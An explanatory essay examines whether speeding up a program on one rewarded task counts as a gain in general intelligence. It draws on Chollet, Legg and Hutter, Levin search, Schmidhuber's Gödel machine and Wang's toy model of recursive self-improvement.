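# Whether optimising a narrow reward such as time-to-solution counts as improvement in general intelligence

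## The objection and the terms it depends on

Suppose a computer program solves a puzzle in 100 seconds. After its developers work on it for a week, it takes 10 seconds, and after another week it takes 1. The timings show that something has improved, but not what. Simple ("toy") models of self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) often rank programs by a measure like this. Wang's model, for example, uses the time a program takes to reach a target. Critics object that a program can keep improving by such a measure while its ability on other problems stays the same or falls.

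Different changes could produce the same three timings. The developers may have bought a faster computer, in which case the program now solves every other puzzle sooner too. They may have found a better search method, which helps with puzzles built like this one and perhaps with no others. Or they may have stored the answer. If the original program tried candidate answers blindly, it might have been able to solve any of ten puzzles given an hour for each. If the final version has one stored answer and no search routine, it solves the first puzzle 100 times faster but can no longer solve the other nine.

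A few terms help distinguish these cases. *Time-to-solution* is the time, steps or attempts a system needs to produce a correct answer. A *reward* is a number that developers select or train a system to increase. If they only use the number to rank programs, it is a *score*. The *task distribution* is the set of tasks on which they judge a system, with the weight they give to each. *Coverage* is the share of those tasks that the system can solve within a stated budget. With a budget of an hour per puzzle, the coverage of the program above fell from ten out of ten to one out of ten. A *narrow gain* is limited to the rewarded task or very similar tasks, while a *general gain* extends across a broad range of tasks, including some that the reward did not cover.

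*Transfer* is improvement on one task caused by training or selection on another. Researchers usually look for it with *held-out tasks*, which developers keep out of training and selection and use only for testing. But as the AI researcher François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers who have seen a test problem can solve it themselves and write the solution into the program, which then passes a test it never trained on. He therefore kept private 200 of the 600 evaluation tasks in his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task shows about three worked examples of one grid of coloured cells turning into another, and the test-taker has three tries at drawing the right output for a new grid. The score is the fraction of tasks solved, a measure of coverage that does not depend on how long the solver took.

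### One argument and three claims

With these terms the objection is short:

1. The reward has risen.
2. The reward covers only some of the tasks that matter for general ability.
3. Performance on the covered tasks does not by itself fix performance on the others.
4. So the rise in reward does not, alone, establish a general gain.

A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Give each task $i$ a weight $w_i$ and call the system's performance on it $p_i$, so that overall performance is the sum of $w_i p_i$. When the system changes, the change in the total has two parts:

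$$\Delta = \sum_{\text{covered}} w_i\,\Delta p_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{not covered}} w_i\,\Delta p_i$$

The reward is evidence about the left-hand sum. The right-hand sum may be positive, zero, or negative enough to cancel the first, and only further evidence can settle which. (If it is zero, the total still goes up. A higher average and a general gain are therefore different things, and someone who reports only the average has not shown breadth.)

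The argument is valid, and its conclusion is modest. A general gain may still have taken place, and either results on held-out tasks or a good reason to expect transfer would provide the further evidence needed. In discussion, though, people often assert something stronger, and they tend to conflate three stronger claims.

The *definitional claim* is that getting faster at one puzzle is not a gain in general intelligence, whatever else follows from it. This claim depends on what "general intelligence" means, so no experiment can test it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. That definition would be exact and simple, but nobody would accept it, because it is too far from what people already mean by the word. Time on a single puzzle is closer to the ordinary meaning than a sprint time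 is, but the two sides disagree about whether it is close enough.

The *transfer claim* is the factual claim that optimising this reward does not improve performance on held-out tasks. Whether it is true of a given system depends on the reward, the training method and how much the held-out tasks differ from the rewarded ones.

The *growth claim* holds that a narrow gain cannot cause a general gain later, even indirectly. Testing it would require a model of the whole process or a long record of such a process.

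A person can hold any of these claims without the others. Suppose a new version of a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run, works ten times faster. It is no more general than before and no better at anything else, so the definitional and transfer claims both hold. But researchers who use it can run more experiments, and if one of those leads to a more general system, the growth claim is false. Conversely, if practice on puzzles improves a system's arithmetic once and nothing further happens, the transfer claim is false but the growth claim holds.

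Chollet's paper makes all three claims within a few pages, but the evidence for them varies in strength. He makes the definitional claim by separating skill from intelligence, as set out below. He supports the transfer claim with a thought experiment about a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one in storage. With enough stored situations, the table could play any video game well, but its ability to deal with anything new would never grow. This shows that skill *can* rise without generalisation, which is all the four-step argument needs, but not that trained systems behave like the table. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had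 found ways to beat it reliably. This is good evidence that the program was brittle within one game, but it does not test transfer to other abilities.

Chollet supports the growth claim with the history of computer chess. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a machine able to beat the best human players would need planning, learning and most other parts of rational thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without any of these, and its builders had learned how to make a chess machine. Chollet concludes that a general ability lets its owner learn chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". This is a weaker claim than saying no path exists, and one research programme is a small sample. In 2019 he also allowed that methods descended from deep learning might later show stronger generalisation, provided someone measured it directly instead of inferring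 it from high skill.

### Why the question matters for self-improvement

Interest in these claims goes back largely to an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than any human can, including machines better than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This kind of loop, in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, is called *recursive self-improvement*.

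Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, so it includes machine design without further argument. The same inference fails for the one-second puzzle solver, because solving a puzzle and designing a better puzzle solver are different tasks. One way to repair the argument is to show that progress on the rewarded task also improves design ability. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a correlation of this sort an explicit premise of his own version of the argument. The other way is to reward machine design as well.

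The second repair shows where the objection is weakest. A system that was good at designing AI systems and poor at everything else would be narrow by most standards, but it might still sustain a loop of improvement. The result would then depend on how the system evaluated its successors. If it kept whichever successor solved one puzzle fastest, it would probably produce a very fast solver of that puzzle, and any more general ability would be a by-product.

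### Three accounts of general ability

Whether a gain counts as "general" depends on how general intelligence is defined, and researchers disagree about the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems already count as artificial general intelligence, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on a psychological profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system learns. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence today. But the split arises because the definitions measure different quantities, which would still be true with newer systems.

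The broadest of the three accounts used here comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. After collecting definitions from psychologists they settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which is any rule that uses everything seen so far to give the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions. An environment $\mu$ returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sum finite. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed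 reference computer. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about a thousandth, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth. The weighted sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each environment has its own reward, so optimising a program for one puzzle optimises only one term in an infinite sum. In Legg and Hutter's example, Deep Blue has a very high expected reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and the program earns little reward in every other environment. They rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and picks the one that looks best 90 per cent of the time, because this learner can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

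On this account a purely narrow gain does count as an improvement, because $\Upsilon$ rises whenever one term rises and none falls. This is awkward for the definitional claim. The increase is usually tiny, however, and a small loss elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose a change raises expected reward from 0.1 to 0.9 in an environment of 20 bits and lowers it by 0.01 in an environment of 5 bits. The gain is about 0.0000008 and the loss about 0.0003, some four hundred times larger. The puzzle's drop from 100 seconds to 1 may not change $\Upsilon$ at all. The formula treats the agent as a rule linking histories to actions, so computing time affects $\Upsilon$ only if an environment gives less reward for late answers. Hutter later distinguished speed from intelligence more explicitly.

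Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition, not a test; a practical test would have to sample environments and use a substitute for $K$. They also concede that a different reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents. They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The choice of weights matters because, with others, a gain at chess might count for much more.

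Chollet objects to a single absolute scale of intelligence. He holds that any measure of intelligence needs a stated scope of tasks, and that people can currently assess only the human scope. His own account starts by distinguishing skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a finished program performs a task, while intelligence is how efficiently whatever produced the program turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with abilities that serve for other things. They can't make the same inference about a machine built for chess, because its skill reflects the intelligence of the engineers who built it.

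In outline, each task contributes the following to a system's intelligence, and Chollet averages the contributions over the scope:

$$\text{value of the task} \times \text{expected}\left[\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before training begins. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the solution that the system would still have to work out, given its starting state and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.5, both with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.15 and the other needs 0.9. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 2 for the first system and 0.5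 for the second, so the first is four times as intelligent on that task. The program with the stored answer scores approximately zero, because it had nothing left to work out.

Chollet leaves computing time out of his main formula for intelligence and lists it among optional additions, so running the same solution faster does not change the score either. But if "time-to-solution" means the number of attempts a system needs on puzzles new to it, a falling number can mean that the system learns from less experience, which is the improvement Chollet wants to measure.

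Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on a reference computer, and Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, argues that this is a more serious problem for Chollet's. Generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two program lengths, and changing the programming language can add a large constant to both. Adding a million to each length turns a ratio of 1 to 100 into 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, which moves a task from almost no difficulty to almost the maximum. Gurevich grants that one can fix a language in advance, but the lengths remain uncomputable. He finds the verbal idea attractive and considers the mathematics inessential to the approach, but he doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one.

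The remaining account comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the *g factor* is the statistical factor that accounts for this correlation. Charles Spearman, who identified the pattern in the early twentieth century, thought it reflected a single general ability that contributes to all other mental abilities.

By this standard, an improvement would have to appear across a varied set of tests, and a faster time on one puzzle would count only as a sign of something wider. A researcher quoted by Gurevich calls the correlation between scores on different tests one of the best-replicated findings in psychology, but its meaning is still disputed. Louis Thurstone, for example, divided intelligence into seven primary abilities. The idea is harder to apply to machines because, as Legg and Hutter note, human tests rely on the assumption that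 the test-taker is not a collection of special-purpose routines written to answer common test questions, which a computer program may be.

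## Whether a faster problem-solver is a more intelligent one

If two programs respond identically to every possible series of inputs, but one responds ten times faster, is the faster one more intelligent? Hutter (2012) asked this in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. He was building on Chalmers's analysis and wanted to distinguish an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which requires only very rapid growth in computing power. To address the question, he considered what happens when someone speeds up an agent, its environment, or both.

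### Speeding up the agent, the environment or both

Suppose an agent receives one observation per second and performs 1,000 steps of computation on each. If the agent and its environment both run ten times faster, the agent still has 1,000 steps per observation and makes the same decisions. Only an external clock would show a difference. Hutter imagines a simulated world whose inhabitants are software. If the computer running it speeds up, they notice nothing unless they can see the outside world, where people appear to slow down but seem no less clever than before.

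If only the agent runs ten times faster, it has 10,000 steps per observation instead of 1,000. Hutter expects its decisions to improve because it can reflect more, but it also gets less information per unit of thinking time, and he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing the agent down. The agent has 100 steps per observation and ten times as many observations per second, so its decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned. Hutter compares this to working with colleagues who respond slowly. If they sped up, your own output would rise. This benefit is also limited, because an agent with finite computing power can only search through so much information.

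In all these cases, decisions change only when the balance between thinking and information changes. Hutter adds that speed is not what makes humans more intelligent than dogs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a similar argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh: however much we speed up a dog's thinking, it will never beat a decent human at chess. The example is persuasive because the dog lacks something that extra time can't supply. We can learn little from it about a system that already has a sound method and only lacks the time to carry it out.

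A chess program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly, but Hutter notes that nobody could run it to completion in our universe. A real program stops early and plays the best move found so far, so on a faster computer it often finds a better move in the same time. Like many AI algorithms, it is an *anytime algorithm*, meaning one can stop it at any moment and get a reasonable answer for the time it had. According to Hutter, some of these algorithms reach the best possible answer if given unlimited computing power, mostly in simple search and planning problems, but on realistic learning problems they level off below it.

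For this reason Hutter concludes that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial". His original question assumes that the two programs behave identically, but an anytime algorithm running under a time limit produces different, usually better, moves on a faster machine. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, perfect play is easy to reach, and two perfect players can differ only in how quickly they move.

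### Three ways to count speed

Legg and Hutter argue in *Universal Intelligence* that speed should be kept out of the definition of intelligence, and they call the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already works within them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, a new kind of computer might one day be vastly more powerful than any we have, and it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used so much computation. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They regard efficiency as a key goal of AI research, but treat it as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

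Some writers on the intelligence explosion take the opposite view and define intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used, where optimisation power is the ability to bring about outcomes that the agent prefers. By this definition, a system that achieves the same result as another with a hundredth of the resources is a hundred times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter's rat is a counterexample, since it would score far higher than the human. A plain ratio can also overrate weak systems that use few resources. One that achieves a tenth as much with a thousandth of the resources scores a hundred times higher. The ranking can also depend on whether resources are measured in seconds, operations, memory or energy. The definition does, however, require optimisation *across domains*, so a high ratio on a single puzzle would not be enough.

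Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, turned the second view into a test procedure. They asked how a very slow agent could count as equally intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same result. They also warned that a definition without time makes building intelligent systems look easier than it is, because exhaustive search would qualify. Their *anytime test* is one that an examiner can stop at any moment, and the score becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. It works as follows:

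1. The agent gets a very simple environment and one microsecond to act in it.
2. When the time is up, the examiner records its average reward, between −1 and 1.
3. The next environment is one the agent has not met before. It is more complex if the reward was positive and simpler if it was negative, and the agent gets one and a half times as long.
4. The final score is the average reward over all the environments used.

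Hernández-Orallo and Dowe choose environments in which random actions earn zero on average, so a very fast agent that acts at random scores zero however long the test lasts. A slow agent, however, loses points. The time allotted to each environment grows during the test and first exceeds one second in the 36th, so an agent that needs one second per action scores zero in the first 35, which take about three seconds in total. Because the time grows so quickly, a ten-minute test has room for only 48 environments, and even with perfect rewards from the 36th onwards the agent could score no more than 0.27. In a year-long test, that maximum would rise to about 0.53. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the influence of speed declines as the test gets longer, but under their rules it declines very slowly.

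Timing also creates a loophole, because an agent could act at random until a lucky reward made its average positive, then stop and keep that score. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop more of an agent's latest rewards from the average the longer it goes without acting.

They also describe a variant of the test that counts interactions instead of seconds, so two agents that behave identically get the same score even if one is much slower. They suggest using both versions. An agent that does badly on the timed test and well on the untimed one is slow but intelligent, and the examiner could report two numbers, one for potential and one for speed. Reporting both numbers is close to Legg and Hutter's separation, and it avoids an arbitrary choice of how many points a second is worth.

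A third view is that speed matters only when it changes coverage, by bringing more tasks within a deadline. Cutting the time to compute tomorrow's weather forecast from three days to an hour makes the forecast useful, but cutting it further to a minute adds nothing if nobody needs it sooner. The main weakness of this view is that coverage depends on the time budget, so the same speed-up can matter a great deal under one deadline and not at all under another. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, accept a similar dependence. They want to measure intelligent behaviour by success per unit of time or computation, but say that the user has to set the balance between time and accuracy when the system is in use, because the right balance depends on the task and the user's needs.

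These views often disagree about the same improvement, and the reason why a system became faster affects the verdict.

### The same steps, run faster

The simplest way for a program to solve problems faster is to run on a faster computer, where it performs the same operations in the same order but finishes sooner. If speed is separate from intelligence, the program is no more intelligent than before. If intelligence is a ratio of performance to resources used, the answer depends on which resource is counted, because performance per second has gone up but performance per operation has not.

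On the deadline view, a faster computer could count as a general gain even though the system has learned nothing. Suppose the budget is one hour, and three tasks would take the program 30 minutes, five hours and a thousand years. A computer ten times faster cuts these times to three minutes, half an hour and a hundred years, so the program can finish two of the tasks within the budget instead of one. Because every computation speeds up by the same factor, the tasks that become feasible may have nothing in common except that they used to take between one and ten hours.

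It does so only if the system already has methods that would succeed with more time, which Walsh's dog doesn't. The system must also be short of computation rather than information, or Hutter's limit applies. For problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, even a large speed-up helps only a little. A search through every string of $n$ binary digits has $2^n$ candidates, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle strings only about ten digits longer.

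Faster execution also bears on the growth claim, that a narrow gain cannot lead to a general gain later. Hutter repeats an argument from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of research. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, then after the first doubling the next two years' worth of research takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, and the intervals add up to four years. Hutter says that physics would probably stop the process in practice before it became infinite. The researchers must be able to do the research to begin with, but they need not become any more intelligent, so any more general system they discovered would result purely from a gain in speed. A program that can only solve one puzzle could not become more general in this way, however fast it ran.

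### A better order of search

A system can also become faster by trying promising candidates earlier. The clearest model is *Levin search*, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. It applies to problems where a proposed answer is easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The method runs all possible programs in parallel and stops when one of them produces a correct answer. A program $l$ bits long gets a share of about $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. If it needs $t$ steps to find the answer, the whole search takes at most about

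$$2^{l}\,t$$

steps. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$, this is roughly a billion steps. If the same program were only 10 bits long, the search would take about a million.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and an experienced solver can use a language in which useful programs are short. Schmidhuber, whose Optimal Ordered Problem Solver extends Levin search to a series of tasks, expresses this starting bias as a probability distribution $P$ over programs. If each program gets a share of the time equal to its probability, a program $p$ that needs $t$ steps finishes after about $t / P(p)$ steps in total. Raising $P(p)$ from one in a million to one in a thousand therefore makes the search a thousand times faster, with the same computer and the same program as the solution.

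Probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so raising some means lowering others. Suppose two programs, each solving a different task, both start with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If training raises the first to 1 in 100 and lowers the second to 1 in 10,000, the system solves the first task ten times faster and the second ten times slower. If it previously solved both just within the deadline, it can no longer solve the second in time. The developers will miss this if their reward depends only on the time taken on the first task.

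A system that reorders its search to solve some tasks faster can limit the slowdown on others by spending half its time on the old distribution over programs and half on the new one. Every program then keeps at least half its old share of the time, so no task takes more than twice as long as before. The new order can be almost harmless to other tasks, and it is a general gain if the programs it favours are useful for many of them. That might be true of a routine for breaking a problem into parts, but it is less likely for a trick that exploits one puzzle's symmetry.

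If speed is separate from intelligence, searching through programs in a much better order counts for little, because the search eventually solves the same problems as long as every program gets some share of the time. Achille and Soatto point out that a system could prove any provable theorem by going through all possible proofs, without ever studying mathematics. If thinking time doesn't matter, a lifelong mathematician has no advantage over this system. Many people would consider that reason enough to reject the separation between speed and intelligence.

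Legg and Hutter have a partial reply, because some environments in their measure give smaller rewards for later success. *Universal Intelligence* gives an example where an agent receives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ for choosing a different action from the previous one. An agent that does this from the third cycle onwards receives a total of 0.25, while one that starts in the tenth receives about 0.002. Finding the right behaviour in fewer attempts therefore raises universal intelligence, but finding it with less computation between attempts does not. If a system's "time-to-solution" is reported to have fallen, readers can't tell whether its universal intelligence has risen unless they know what the time consists of.

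On the other two views a better order of search is a real improvement, and a theorem from Achille and Soatto says how far it can carry over to new tasks. For problems with a checker, let $S$ be the largest factor by which training on data $D$ can speed up the search for a solution $h$. Their result is

$$\log_2 S = I(h : D)$$

The quantity on the right, the algorithmic mutual information, is roughly the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. If the data shorten it by 20 bits, the solver can be up to about a million times faster. If the solution has nothing in common with the data, training gives no speed-up. The formula assumes ideal learning, so a real system may gain less. Achille and Soatto admit that the setting is narrow, since in most real problems a system has to learn what counts as success as well as how to achieve it.

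They also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generated the tasks and the training data. If a 10-bit program can generate all the training puzzles, training on them can make the solver at most about a thousand times faster on further puzzles from the same source. So a solver that trains on endless variants of one simple puzzle will eventually stop getting faster.

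Achille and Soatto make the strongest conceptual case for rewarding speed. A system with unlimited computation that is rewarded only for correct answers can find them by brute force and learn nothing from its training. They call such systems "savants" and warn that benchmark scores could rise while insight falls. A system that has to solve new tasks quickly can't rely on brute force. It must extract at least as many bits from past data as the logarithm of its speed-up. So time-to-solution can be evidence of learning that accuracy alone would miss. But this argument is about unforeseen tasks. If the test puzzle was in the training data, the system may be fast only because it memorised the answer.

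Even a perfect order of search cannot bring the time below $t$, the running time of the best program for the task, so on fixed hardware the gains on any one task eventually stop. Hutter similarly thinks it implausible, though he does not prove it, that an intelligence explosion could occur on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. In theory, solvers can come close to $t$ without any experience. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes an algorithm that solves any well-defined problem as quickly as the fastest program with a correctness proof, apart from a factor of 5 and additional terms that matter less as problems get larger. If running time on very large problems were the test of general intelligence, this algorithm would already be close to the maximum. Performance on problems of ordinary size distinguishes practical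 systems, and at that size the overheads that this kind of theory sets aside can dominate.

### A stored answer

The remaining cause is memory, as in the earlier program that kept one stored answer and no search routine. In Levin's scheme, this is the extreme case of a better order of search, with all the probability on a program that prints one answer. Storing an answer harms general ability only when it displaces something else. The program could no longer solve the other nine puzzles because it had lost its search routine. If it had spent half its time checking the stored answer and half on its old search, those puzzles would have taken at most twice as long.

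Whether storing an answer is beneficial depends on what else the answer can be used for. A stored chess move helps in one position, whereas a stored theorem can shorten thousands of later proofs. Programs that use the theorem as a component are shorter, so the search finds them sooner. Schmidhuber designed his problem solver around this kind of reuse. He notes that a learner may also have to improve how it uses earlier solutions, which would be a small case of recursive self-improvement.

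An answer that solves only its own puzzle is a less certain case. On the deadline view, it adds at most one task to coverage, and nothing if the old program already met the deadline. On the ratio view, it can look like an enormous improvement, because looking something up uses almost no resources, unless the denominator includes the memory and the work that went into finding the answer. The ratio view therefore needs the requirement of optimisation across domains. Someone could try to satisfy that requirement with a table of answers to every question in every domain, but the table grows too quickly with question length. It needs about a million entries for 20-bit questions and about $10^{30}$ for 100-bit questions.

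Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, provided it performs well in a wide range of environments, so a large enough lookup table would count as intelligent on their view. They observe that the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle used similar examples against the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and that the same objection applies to any test based only on outward behaviour. One suggested remedy is to require the system to store its knowledge in compressed form, which excludes a plain table. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead make memorisation harder by never giving an agent the same environment twice. This works if neither the agent nor its developers could have prepared for the environments in advance.

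The three causes produce different results when researchers time a system on many tasks instead of one. A faster computer shortens every solution time by roughly the same factor and leaves the number of operations unchanged. A better search order reduces the number of operations on tasks whose solutions share structure with the training data, but may increase it on others. A stored answer sharply reduces the number of operations on one task but hardly changes it on a slightly altered version, such as the same puzzle with different numbers.

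## Toy models that score a program by its time to a target

A formal model of self-improvement has to define improvement in advance, and several models define it in terms of time. The most ambitious of them is the *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would be an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on formulas that refer to themselves inspired it.

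### A program that rewrites itself only on proof

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One works on the task, such as controlling a robot or solving a mathematical problem. The other searches for proofs, using a version of Levin search to decide what to try first. Its proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a *utility function*, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The proof searcher tries candidate rewrites together with candidate proofs until it proves that switching to the new code now has higher utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. The machine then switches to the new code, which may also replace the proof searcher.

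The phrase "and searching on" means that the utility of keeping the old code includes the chance that it finds a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that waiting isn't worth it, which is why Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it shows optimality only for the utility function the designer chose. The machine also has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove.

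In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the reward depends only on the time to solution. The machine must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it receives $1/t$, where $t$ is the time it needs to produce and verify the first proof. Settling the conjecture in a thousand steps therefore earns a thousand times as much as settling it in a million.

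Some rewrites that raise this reward would help with other problems too. Schmidhuber mentions doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which should be easy to justify and would also help the machine prove other theorems faster. But if the machine could prove that deleting its geometry routines would speed up its work on Goldbach's conjecture, it would delete them. Schmidhuber counts it as an advantage that the machine has to prove only what serves its goal. Hutter's fast algorithm for well-defined problems, by contrast, looks for programs that provably work on every input, even when only one input is of interest. The Gödel machine saves that effort, but it also drops the requirement that would have forced the solution to be general.

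A variant of the machine accepts any rewrite that provably does not lower its utility. With the $1/t$ reward, this variant could discard abilities it doesn't need for the Goldbach problem, even if discarding them gained it nothing.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments "reward is maximized by becoming dumb". If a task rewards repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher, and this counts as an optimal self-improvement by its own standard. It may change its utility function only if the change scores better under the old one, so it has no independent standard for judging the deletion.

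In another of his examples, a robot has to find hidden fuel depots in a partly unknown environment, and its reward is proportional to how long it survives. The design is the same, but this reward favours exploring and predicting, and a robot that deleted those abilities would soon run out of fuel. A general method of self-improvement can therefore increase or reduce general ability.

### Wang's four programs

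*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) describes a much simpler model, in which the effect of the reward can be seen in numbers. The model has a finite set of programs, which only generate programs from the same set, with fixed probabilities. The system has one current program at a time. At each step this program generates a candidate, and the candidate replaces the current program only if its score is better. The system keeps no record of earlier steps.

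Wang picks one program as the target and scores every program by the expected number of steps from it to the target, so lower is better. This looks circular, because the number of steps depends on which replacements the system accepts, and that depends on the scores. He gets round the problem by working outwards from the target:

1. Give the target a score of 0 and every other program a score of infinity.
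2. For each program that still has an infinite score, work out the expected number of steps to the target if the system accepts only programs that already have finite scores.
3. Give the program with the smallest result that result as its score.
4. Repeat until every program has a finite score.

If a program generates an already scored program $k$ with probability $q_k$, and that program's score is $S_k$, the calculation in step 2 is

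$$E = \frac{1 + \sum_k q_k S_k}{\sum_k q_k}$$

Wang proves that scores assigned later are never lower than scores assigned earlier, so the finished list is consistent with the replacement rule.

His example has four programs, with these probabilities:

| Current program | Generates p1 | Generates p2 | Generates p3 | Generates p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| p2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
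| p3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |

A program's score is the average number of steps it needs to reach the target, p1, which scores 0. Program p2 generates p1 three times in four, so it scores 1/0.75 = 1.33. Program p3 can reach p1 directly or through p2, so it scores (1 + 0.25 × 1.33)/0.5 = 2.67. Program p4 never generates p1 and has to go through p2, so it scores 1/0.58 + 1.33 = 3.06. A system that starts with p3 may move to p2 and then to p1, where it stays.

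This calculation doesn't use the top row of the table. Program p1 is the target, so it scores 0 whatever it generates. If it produced only copies of itself, all four scores would stay the same. Wang introduces the score as a measure of a program's ability to generate good future programs, but it doesn't measure that for the winning program.

### A million programs and a ready-made score

Wang then ran simulations with between 2 and $2^{20}$ (about a million) programs. The first program in each set generated all the others with equal probability. Each of the others generated programs from its own random subset, usually of 10 to 100 programs, with random weights. He generated ten sets of each size and found that the expected number of steps from the first program to the target grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs ($R^2$ = 0.983). In a further 100 runs on a single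 set of $2^{20}$ programs, the system reached the target every time.

Logarithmic growth means that doubling the number of programs adds only a roughly constant number of steps. A program that was never replaced and generated all $2^{20}$ programs with equal probability would need about a million attempts on average to hit the target.

However, the comparison leaves out the time needed to compute the scores. Wang admits in his discussion that computing them in advance takes longer than going through every program to find the best one. The scores are in effect a table of distances to the target, and filling it in requires knowing where the target is and how all the programs are connected. When each program in a random network leads to dozens of others, most of them are probably only a few moves from the target, so a system with a complete distance table will almost certainly find a short route.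 The simulations therefore show that improvement can be fast once a perfect score exists, but not that a system could obtain such a score with little computation. Wang describes that problem as open. He also leaves open what would happen with a biased or noisy score.

The mailing-list post *Is there a model for RSI?* had asked for a stricter model, in which simple simulated agents improve themselves "without relying on an external intelligence test or fitness function". Wang's model doesn't meet that condition, because the scores come from outside and the programs never affect them.

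### The same programs with another target

Wang calculates the scores only with p1 as the target. The figures that follow come from applying his procedure to the same four programs with each of the others as the target.

When the target is p4, program p3 scores 4 because it generates p4 a quarter of the time. Program p2 can't generate p4 but generates p3 a quarter of the time, so it takes an average of 4 steps to reach p3 and another 4 to reach p4, for a score of 8. Program p1 has a 1 per cent chance of generating each of the other three, so its score is (1 + 0.01 × 4 + 0.01 × 8)/0.03 = 37.3. The scores of p1 to p4 are therefore 37.3, 8, 4 and 0, and the ranking is exactly reversed.

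| Starting program | Target p1 | Target p2 | Target p3 | Target p4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 27.2 |
| p2 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3.33 |
| p3 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 0 | 4 | 2.38 |
| p4 | 3.06 | 1.72 | 5.72 | 0 | 2.63 |

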